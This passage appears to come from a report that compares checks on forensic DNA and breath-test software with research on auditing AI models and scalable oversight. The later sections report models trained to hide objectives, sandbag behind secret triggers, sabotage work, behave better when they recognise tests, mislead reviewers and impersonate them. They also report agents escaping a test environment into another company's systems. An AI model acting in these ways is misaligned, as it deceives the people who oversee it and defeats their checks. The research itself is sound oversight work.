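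His point that no code review had found any of the faults was stronger, but the comparison is uneven. Laboratories have run STRmix on real cases for years, while outside reviewers had a few days and often could not run the code. The list also omits any faults caught before release, when, as Buckleton and colleagues note, programmers continually review their own code.

### Faults in programs with public code

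Anyone can read the code of Lab Retriever, one of the programs that Cybergenetics ran in *Anderson*. Buckleton and colleagues, working with Keith Inman, found two faults in it by running the simplest test, a clean sample from one person. One fault made the program treat any drop-out chance below 5% as 5%. In the earlier example of a faint sample showing only alleles A, B and C, a laboratory that chose 2% would have got a ratio of about 0.9 instead of 0.4, hiding most of the evidence that the suspect did not contribute. Apparently nobody had noticed either fault by reading the code.

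A much more serious fault, in EuroForMix, surfaced when developers from both EuroForMix and STRmix compared the two programs on mixtures with known contributors. For one true contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 6 × 10^19, while EuroForMix gave 1 in 56. EuroForMix's ratio was about 1 in 590,000 at one locus where an analyst could easily pick out that person's two peaks. Øyvind Bleka, EuroForMix's main developer, traced the problem to how the program handled stutter and announced a correction in March 2021.

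Buckleton and colleagues then compared an affected version with the corrected one on 13 four-person mixtures. The ratio changed more than a thousandfold in nine of 52 comparisons with true contributors and in 718 of 3,198 with non-contributors. They thought ordinary validation should have caught a fault this large. They also struggled to see it in the code even after Bleka pointed them to the right lines.

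Nathan Adams's team discovered FST's undisclosed function in a similar way. Adams recalled in an email that the team became concerned when its copy of FST gave a different ratio from the one the city laboratory had published for a sample called "Pen B". The team then found the cause in the code. Buckleton and colleagues accept that someone reading the code could have found the function without the test. They also think defendants should have access to code, though on terms that protect the developer.

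### A skipped thermometer reading

Technicians calibrate New Jersey's Alcotest with a solution of known alcohol content, heated to 34 degrees Celsius to imitate breath. A warm solution gives off more alcohol vapour than a cool one. If the solution is too cool, the vapour contains less alcohol than the machine is set for, and the machine will then overstate the alcohol in drivers' breath.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) accepted evidence that an error of one degree changes readings by 7%. A driver whose true figure was 0.075 could then get just over 0.080, enough for a conviction. (The court's own example gives 0.082, which would require an error of about 9%.)

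New Jersey therefore required technicians to check the solution with a separate thermometer with accuracy traceable to national standards. Prosecutors accused Marc Dennis, a state police sergeant, of skipping this check on three machines and signing certificates saying he had done it. He was indicted in 2016. According to WHYY's *20,000 DWI cases cast in doubt by N.J. Supreme Court ruling*, he had overseen Alcotests in five counties since 2008. The state identified 20,667 people who had given breath samples on machines he had calibrated, and according to an order by the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019), more than 13,000 cases ended in a finding of guilt.

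The state argued, reasonably, that the missing check made little difference. Two other probes measured the temperature during calibration, no other state using the Alcotest required the extra thermometer, and the state claimed that ten things would have to go wrong at once to produce a bad result. Joseph Lisa, the retired judge who heard the evidence, thought three fairly minor errors would be enough. Dräger had made and calibrated both probes, so one mistake in its laboratory could have made both wrong in the same way. Thomas Brettell, who designed the procedure, testified that he had added the thermometer to guard against such a shared error.

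The New Jersey Supreme Court excluded the results of every Alcotest calibrated without the check. It did not need to find that any machine had given a wrong reading. Eileen Cassidy had pleaded guilty solely because of her breath result, and the court vacated her conviction after her death. The court was still dealing with the consequences of its ruling six years later, in *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024).

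*Cassidy* also shows a weakness in the argument that courts can trust a machine that keeps measuring known samples correctly. The technician knows what the machine should read only if the sample solution is at the right temperature. If nobody has independently checked the temperature, the machine can pass the test and still be wrong.

### Withheld records and incorrect statements

The dispute in Massachusetts was about what officials disclosed. In *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, drivers challenged the Alcotest 9510, the model used in Washington. Judge Robert Brennan found in 2017 that the machine was reliable, but he rejected results from before September 2014 because the state's Office of Alcohol Testing had no written calibration procedures at the time. Defence lawyers then learned that the office had withheld hundreds of records of failed calibrations.

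In *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), Massachusetts's highest court excluded Alcotest 9510 results from June 2011 to April 2019, a ruling that affected about 27,000 people. The experts who had assessed the machine's reliability needed to see how often calibration failed and under what conditions, even though a technician may have repaired a failed machine before it could misread a driver's breath.

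Laboratory statements can also be wrong when the software has worked properly. LabOnline's *Qld forensic scientists provided misleading information* describes an inquiry into Queensland's laboratory, which had reported finding no DNA in some cases where it had detected DNA. The inquiry recommended correcting statements going back to 2018. AAP's *Scandal hit DNA laboratory audits hundreds of cases* describes a separate review of almost 1,000 statements, which the laboratory began after a scientist noticed a typing error while testifying. Between 10% and 15% of the first 300 contained mistakes such as a wrong date or case number. The laboratory's director said the underlying science was right.

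### DNA files that someone could alter

Every DNA program starts from a file that records the peaks. In May 2026, researchers found that someone could change these files without the standard laboratory software detecting it. Forensic Magazine's *Security Flaw Left Popular DNA Software Vulnerable to Hacking for 30 Years* reports that most American crime laboratories use the software and that the weakness has probably existed since 1995.

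The manufacturer, Thermo Fisher Scientific, knows of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, and an intruder would first need access to a laboratory's computers. The company has released updates that add digital signatures, which let a laboratory check whether a file has changed since the instrument produced it. It will not update its oldest products, and the new signatures cannot show whether someone altered a file before the update.

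Reviewing or validating STRmix or TrueAllele would not reveal that the peaks had been altered, and neither would running several programs, because they would all analyse the same data. A laboratory could retest the original DNA, if any is left, or compare the file with a copy it gave the defence earlier.

### One bed cover and six relatives

In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, prosecutors wanted to use DNA from a comforter as evidence of an assault, but a federal judge in New York excluded it in March 2025. In a brief supporting Johnston, Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025) argue that the analyst compared the wrong hypotheses.

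Six biological relatives had used the comforter. A likelihood ratio usually compares the suspect with an unrelated person, but here the realistic alternatives included people who shared much of the suspect's DNA. In the earlier ten-locus example, the ratio drops from about 10^17 to about 140,000 when the alternative is a full brother. The program can calculate both ratios correctly, but the analyst can't tell which one suits the case without being told who used the item.

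According to Hausman and colleagues, the judge found that the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed and that the laboratory had gaps in its ability to handle such a complex sample. The judge also excluded the evidence as irrelevant, because nobody disputed that Johnston's DNA was on a comforter he used. Even a perfect likelihood ratio could not have shown whether the DNA came from an assault or from ordinary use. The government appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

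Lemieux had reached a different result in the Caneiro case, which also involved a family. Buckleton had testified that the samples required STRmix to separate only two relatives at a time, which it can do. Other judges have objected when laboratories went beyond what they had tested. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell*, the laboratory had apparently validated STRmix for mixtures of up to three people but used it on a mixture with four assumed contributors. In *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, the judge excluded a STRmix result after the defence argued that at least six people's DNA was on the gun.

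### Which checks could have found each fault

The table sorts the main examples by where the fault was.

| Place | Example | Reach | Checks that could have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Treating a relative as an unrelated stranger (*Johnston*) | One comforter | Asking who used the item; calculating a second ratio for relatives; tests on mixtures from families |
| Code | STRmix's Queensland fault | 60 cases, with 23 or 24 new statements | Recalculating each step; running the same sample in two ways |
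| Calibration | The skipped thermometer reading (*Cassidy*) | 20,667 people | An independent thermometer; a recorded reading for each calibration |
| Input data | DNA files open to alteration | No known misuse | Digital signatures; retesting the DNA |
| Operator | Bode's mistaken exclusion in the Caneiro case | One sample examined in court | A second analyst; rerunning the program |
| Disclosure | Withheld calibration failures (*Hallinan*) | About 27,000 people | Access to complete records; an outside audit |

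Reading the code could have helped with only one of these six problems, and Buckleton and colleagues doubt that it would have. Validation studies of DNA software usually start with error-free files, trained staff and unrelated contributors, so they can also miss most of these problems. Validation studies remain the best way to learn how often the software implicates the wrong person when everything else has gone right.

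The table counts the cases that a fault put in doubt, not the results that were wrong. A technician who skips a check puts every later test on the machine in doubt, whereas a coding fault may take effect only with rare inputs and may also be harder to notice. Queensland's staff noticed the STRmix fault because the program had two ways to calculate the same ratio and only one of them was wrong.

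## Experiments on inspecting AI models for hidden flaws

Judges had to guess whether reading the code of TrueAllele or STRmix would reveal faults that tests had missed, because nobody had a list of the software's faults. AI researchers can measure how much inspection helps by running "auditing games". They train a flaw into a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditors find it with different kinds of access. In these games, access to the inside of a model has sometimes helped a great deal and has sometimes made auditors do worse.

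### What an auditor can see inside a model

The source code of a large language model reveals almost nothing about how the model behaves. It mainly tells a computer to multiply the input by billions of weights, one layer after another. The same code could run a model that gives sound medical advice and, with different weights, one that gives dangerous advice.

An auditor with inside access can work with the model's weights, training data and activations. With the weights, the auditor can run a private copy of the model, alter it or train it further. The auditor can also search the training data, which is the text used to produce the weights. Activations are the numbers each layer calculates while the model processes a particular input. They are like the intermediate results that Steven Myers recalculated for STRmix, except that nobody designed them and they have no labels.

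Researchers have tools for guessing what activations represent. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is a lie. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into thousands of "features", each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. Steering adds numbers to the activations to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way. None of these tools gives an auditor anything as clear as the name of FST's undisclosed function and the comment explaining it.

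An auditor without inside access can only send text to the model and read its replies, usually through an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model).

### The 2025 game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often use a second program, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them. To imitate this risk, the researchers trained a model on documents describing such mistakes and then trained it to exploit them. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever a reward model would score highly, even if users would not want it. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

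Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of them found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed had only API access, while access to the weights and training data led to success. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) credits the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed the teams towards the objective. The game also introduced a prompting trick in which the auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information the model has learned to withhold when it answers as an assistant.

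This is good evidence for inside access, but it comes from one model and four teams, and it can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data. Searching the data was unusually promising here because the researchers had put documents about the flaw into it, whereas a flaw that arose by accident might have left no such documents.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out its own investigation. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the agent solved it in 13% of single attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many parallel attempts raised the rate to 42%. Success again depended on inside tools and a search of the training data. In one published run, the agent used an inside tool to guess that the model recommended bottled water too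 often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. Bricken and colleagues had developed the agent on this same puzzle, so its success rate may overstate its ability.

Another of their agents found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with the models. A person then had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real problems.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

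*AuditBench* is a much larger experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each one into four models, using a different method for each model. An auditing agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

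| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Inside access? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | No | 30.9% |
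| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need access to the model's internals. The value of the tools that did need it depended on how the researchers had trained the model. These tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training in concealment, but hardly changed it on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations. On models with stronger concealment training, the agent did three or four percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

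Extra information can make an auditor worse. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. In another case, a model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue by showing features about the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

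The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models are more capable, and a stronger auditor might get more from the tools for looking inside a model. Every model in the experiment had a planted flaw, so the experiment couldn't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model.

### False alarms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, included benign models in a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. One of these, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on many tasks unless the input began with a secret string. The other, Oak, did badly on hacking exercises when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation, but did well when the indentation was two spaces. Two of the three benign models had odd habits,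 such as overusing double negatives, which the team opposing the auditors had added to confuse them.

The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours, but at first they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They thought Cedar was the only model safe to deploy, and gave each benign model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging. One of the benign models was a copy of the small model they used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

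Probes had correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct worked answer restored its full ability, which exposed its sandbagging. That brought them to two right out of five, still below the average for coin-flipping. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, though later analysis suggests it would have worked. Training also improved some benign models, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

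With one team and so few models, the game can't give a reliable error rate. The auditors' opponents had also designed the models to deceive, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. Changing a model helped these auditors more than looking at its activations. Nathan Adams made a related argument about DNA software when he asked to run the code in a debugger instead of only reading it.

Auditing worked better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly distinguished these models from two benign ones within two hours, using test conversations and no tools for looking inside the models. The agent's own summaries and scores were enough to identify only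 one of the three saboteurs.

The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, some of which included an explicit statement of intent to sabotage. That evidence was lost when the agent averaged its scores over about 2,100 conversations. NIST objected to overall reliability figures for DNA software for the same reason, that an average can hide what happens in individual cases.

### Which questions need inside access

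Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model on three tasks, and got different results on each. They scored two of the tasks by AUROC. In detecting lies, AUROC is the chance that the auditor's method rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

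The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Access to the model's internals barely helped, while more queries and a larger auditing model helped a lot. This makes sense because the difference is an average over the model's outputs, much as a false-inclusion rate is an average over a DNA program's outputs.

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only the model's yes-or-no outputs, it scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries it made. It did better as it saw more of the model's layers. Inside access had also exposed the mismatch between FST and its published description.

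Results for detecting lies by language models fell in between. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer, it scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and that layer's activations, it scored 0.98, and adding activations from more layers improved the score little.

Tools for inspecting a model's internals can also make one flaw easier to find and a similar-looking one harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave medical models biases toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, treating young patients aggressively or giving Asian patients low doses. They then had an agent audit 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but one of them, steering, made it worse at finding the age bias.

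Planted flaws may be a poor guide to natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train the same harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines, into small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk was about equally strong. How easily tools that look inside a model revealed a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks that the researchers mixed into a model's ordinary training, where an accidental flaw would arise, were often harder to find than those they added afterwards. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether tools that help in these games would help find flaws that nobody planted.

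### When a model recognises the test

Tests with known answers are useful only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in real use. A breath machine measures the test solution and the driver's breath in the same way. It could treat them differently only if a programmer had written an instruction to do so, and someone reading the code could find that instruction. A language model processes the wording of the test, and training can make it tend to respond to signs of a test, such as an implausible scenario, even if nobody intended this.

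Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies beat that company's older ones. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model may not consider the question unless asked.

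Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested 20% of the time at the start of its training and 80% by the end. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with AUROC scores above 0.7.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another study in which the same kind of change had little or no effect on the answers of several reasoning models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes much more talk of testing than in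 earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour so far.

A clean result can be much less reassuring if the model recognises even some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 100. If it mistakes every test for a real conversation, a tester who runs 300 tests has about a 95% chance of seeing the problem. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 26%. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, running more tests won't reveal the problem.

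Some evaluators have responded by refusing to report results they don't trust. According to the system card quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A forensic laboratory does something similar when it reports a DNA mixture as unsuitable for comparison.

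Others try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI researchers took real conversations, removed the original model's last answer and had the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that even after they replaced the last nine messages, how test-like a conversation appeared still depended on which company's model had originally written it.

A third method changes the model instead of the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, and it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This is one of the best arguments for giving auditors access to a model's internals, because they can't adjust activations with only an API. But Hua and colleagues had planted the behaviour themselves,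 and the same adjustment might not work on a model that had developed it by accident.

### Variable answers, new versions and open-ended tasks

Forensic programs usually give the same or a similar result each time they run. But a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it may do a task properly once and sabotage it the next time. When Treutlein and colleagues tested their two subtler saboteur models on ordinary coding tasks from Claude users, fewer than 1% of the answers contained blatant sabotage. A tester who tried a few such tasks once each would probably have seen no blatant sabotage.

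AI models also change quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and one for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic later released versions 5.1 of Fable and Mythos. STRmix's developers can list the lines of code they changed in a new version, but further training can alter weights throughout an AI model, and a list of the altered weights would not show which behaviours had changed. An audit of the old version is therefore weak evidence about the new one.

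Testers can't always be sure which model they have tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safeguards stopped some test questions from reaching Fable 5. In the company's own apps, an older model answered them, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model gave each answer. The API returned a refusal for the same questions, and an evaluator could either count the refusal as a failure or send the question to the older model. The experts in *Ellis* had a comparable problem with their two copies of TrueAllele.

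The range of possible tasks may be the hardest difference to handle. A DNA program always receives a set of peaks, so a laboratory can list the main things to vary when testing it. Nobody has a similar list for a system that accepts any request. The tests Anthropic withheld for Haiku 4.5 contained many variants of only three scenarios. One *AuditBench* model gave nothing but praise to people who appeared to work at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Few testers would think to check for that.

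Methods that do well on familiar problems can also fail on new ones. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors scored 0.99 with full access on the kind of lie they were trained on, but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more examples often made them slightly worse at detecting those other kinds.

AI testers have some advantages over forensic laboratories. They can run thousands of conversations without preparing physical samples, and they can repeat a test on an exact copy of the model.

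### What outside evaluators could see and publish in 2026

Outside evaluators usually have less access than the auditors in these games. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they often have only API access and that the developer decides whether to give them more. Its examples of deeper access include testing by the American and British governments' AI institutes and pilot projects with two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also describes external testing by METR. Some developers don't name the outsiders who test their models.

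Under the European Union's Code of Practice, AI developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice, and that evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. Companies have reasons to be cautious, since an outsider with enough access could leak valuable secrets, and supporting evaluators takes staff time.

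In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Its terms were unusually strict. The researchers could investigate seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on advanced AI did not require the company to report the incident, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

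The public got a report from OpenAI's investigation but not from the review of TrueAllele in *Ellis*. In *Ellis*, however, a judge set the terms of the review and the defence could ask for better ones, while OpenAI's investigators could not ask a court to change theirs.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to give inside access could offer evaluators more data or computing power instead. On their results, this would work well for measuring unequal treatment of two groups but poorly for checking whether a company has reported its model's real answers, because extra queries did not help expose the dishonest developer.

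## Experiments in which weaker reviewers judge stronger AI systems

The auditors in the hidden-flaw games were investigating a model, but most people who rely on AI have only its answer and must decide whether to accept it. Researchers call this wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

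Experimenters test whether weaker reviewers can judge stronger AI systems by using questions whose answers the experimenters know and the reviewers don't. They can't use superhuman answers, because nobody would know which ones were right. The reviewer may be a layperson, a smaller AI model, or someone who can't see a document that the stronger system can read. The experimenter gives the reviewer some form of help from the stronger system and counts how often the reviewer reaches the right answer. This known-answer test measures the reviewer and the help together.

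Interpreting the results of these experiments requires knowing how accurate the reviewer and the stronger system each are alone. The system's accuracy matters because a reviewer could simply copy its answers. Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant did alone and better than they did unaided.

### Four kinds of help

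Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. A typical experiment runs like this:

1. The experimenter picks a question with two possible answers, one of them right.
2. Two copies of a strong model each receive one answer to defend.
3. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. They read each other's arguments and reply, usually for three rounds in total.
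5. The reviewer reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the reviewer can ask the adviser questions. The experimenter usually makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, so a reviewer who always believes the adviser scores 50%. That makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. If the adviser could choose its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same reviewer would score 90%.

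In a third method, one model writes an answer and a second model, the critic, agrees with it or objects. The critic doesn't have to defend a rival answer. The reviewer then decides whether to accept the answer.

The fourth method changes how the stronger model writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that this checker would accept, and a "sneaky" model to write wrong solutions that would fool it. As they repeated this cycle, the checker became harder to fool. People working under time pressure became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky model's. Readers therefore benefit only if the model they are using was trained like the helpful one.

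### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked reviewers questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read.

| Help | Accuracy of human reviewers | Accuracy of AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

An AI reviewer that could read the story scored about 92%. Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to win approval. This made reviewers more accurate when advisers debated each other, but less accurate when there was a single adviser. The single-adviser result matters because people normally use AI this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that in an earlier experiment,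 people made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

The reviewers in Khan and colleagues' experiment didn't have the story, but they could have understood it if they had read it. The advisers could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Debate may have helped mainly by showing reviewers the right passages, which wouldn't help someone who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

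Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate between stronger models helps a weaker model judge their answers. On all nine tasks, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the reviewer did better with debate than with a single adviser. But when the reviewer could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no advantage over the reviewer answering alone.

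In another version of the experiment, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Reviewers found the adviser equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. An honest adviser can therefore mislead a reviewer by being mistaken, much as a programmer can sincerely vouch for code that contains a bug. Reviewers were much better at rejecting a wrong choice when a second model argued against it.

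### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They had models play four games in which one side tries to deceive the other, and rated both sides using Elo, a rating system from chess. A player rated 400 points higher than its opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

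They then calculated the chance of success if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time.

| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the liar in a group) | 13.5% |
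| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable reviewers judged it better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. On one of the four sets of debate questions, however, more capable reviewers judged hardly any better.

These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of simple games, so they are a poor guide to the failure rate of any real system. The differences between the games are more informative. A method that works for settling factual questions may be of little help in finding a deliberate flaw in a long program.

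### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a reviewer who can already see all the evidence, in this case both the problem and the proposed answer. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles, with a weaker model reviewing a stronger one in each pair.

In three of the pairs, adding a critic raised the reviewer's score by 7 to 16 points compared with a single adviser, on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

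Elasky and colleagues traced this to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the unaided reviewer at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the reviewer had to check the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts they examined from one unsuccessful pair, the reviewer did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. When there was a critic, the reviewer summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which one matters more.

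One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. A second adviser on the same side didn't close the gap on the programming problems, probably because it added advocacy but no independent check.

Very weak reviewers may need a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest reviewers did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger reviewers did about 3% worse, apparently because they could learn something from the conflict.

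### Debates that start from a mistaken belief

Jurors and other laypeople often have an opinion before anyone presents an argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. About half held a mistaken general belief about their topic. Participants in the main debate condition chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Several AI models did the same, without any planted belief.

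| Reviewer | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who questioned a single adviser didn't improve.

Debate clearly moved people in the right direction, but 57.6% is not much better than chance. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and a group that size could reach that figure by guessing. Carro and colleagues' conclusion that debate is a viable path to human oversight is therefore stronger than this result alone supports.

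Combining several people's judgments in a vote that gave more weight to confident answers raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion could make AI reviewers less accurate. In panels of copies of one model, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When the panel didn't have to agree, reviewers in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. That pattern reversed when the panel contained different models. Using different models as reviewers is therefore worthwhile, even though the study of more than 350 models found that different models still share many errors.

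### Training a model to win approval

The experiments so far mostly used models that had already been trained. Developers also use reviewers' verdicts to train models, which rewards a model for whatever the reviewer approves, including convincing mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training on an imperfect measure of human approval taught models to persuade people of wrong answers. A comparison model trained using the true answers became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, this model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it, so people often marked themselves as unsure. Approval can therefore be a poor measure of accuracy, whether it is high or low.

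Later experiments have reproduced the problem with AI reviewers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), small models practised school arithmetic problems and earned a reward when a reviewer marked their answer correct. With one weak reviewer, the share of answers marked correct rose from 62% to 100%, while the share that were actually correct fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy stayed at about 33%, so the drop came from training on the reviewer's approval.

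The mistakes were often easy to miss. One solution had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest reviewer accepted it. Larger reviewers from the same family of models were harder to fool, but this training did not produce a detectable improvement in accuracy on new problems in any of the 12 combinations of model and reviewer.

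Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried to prevent reward hacking by adding a critic during training. Their model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model reviewed the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the reviewer, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The reviewer's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

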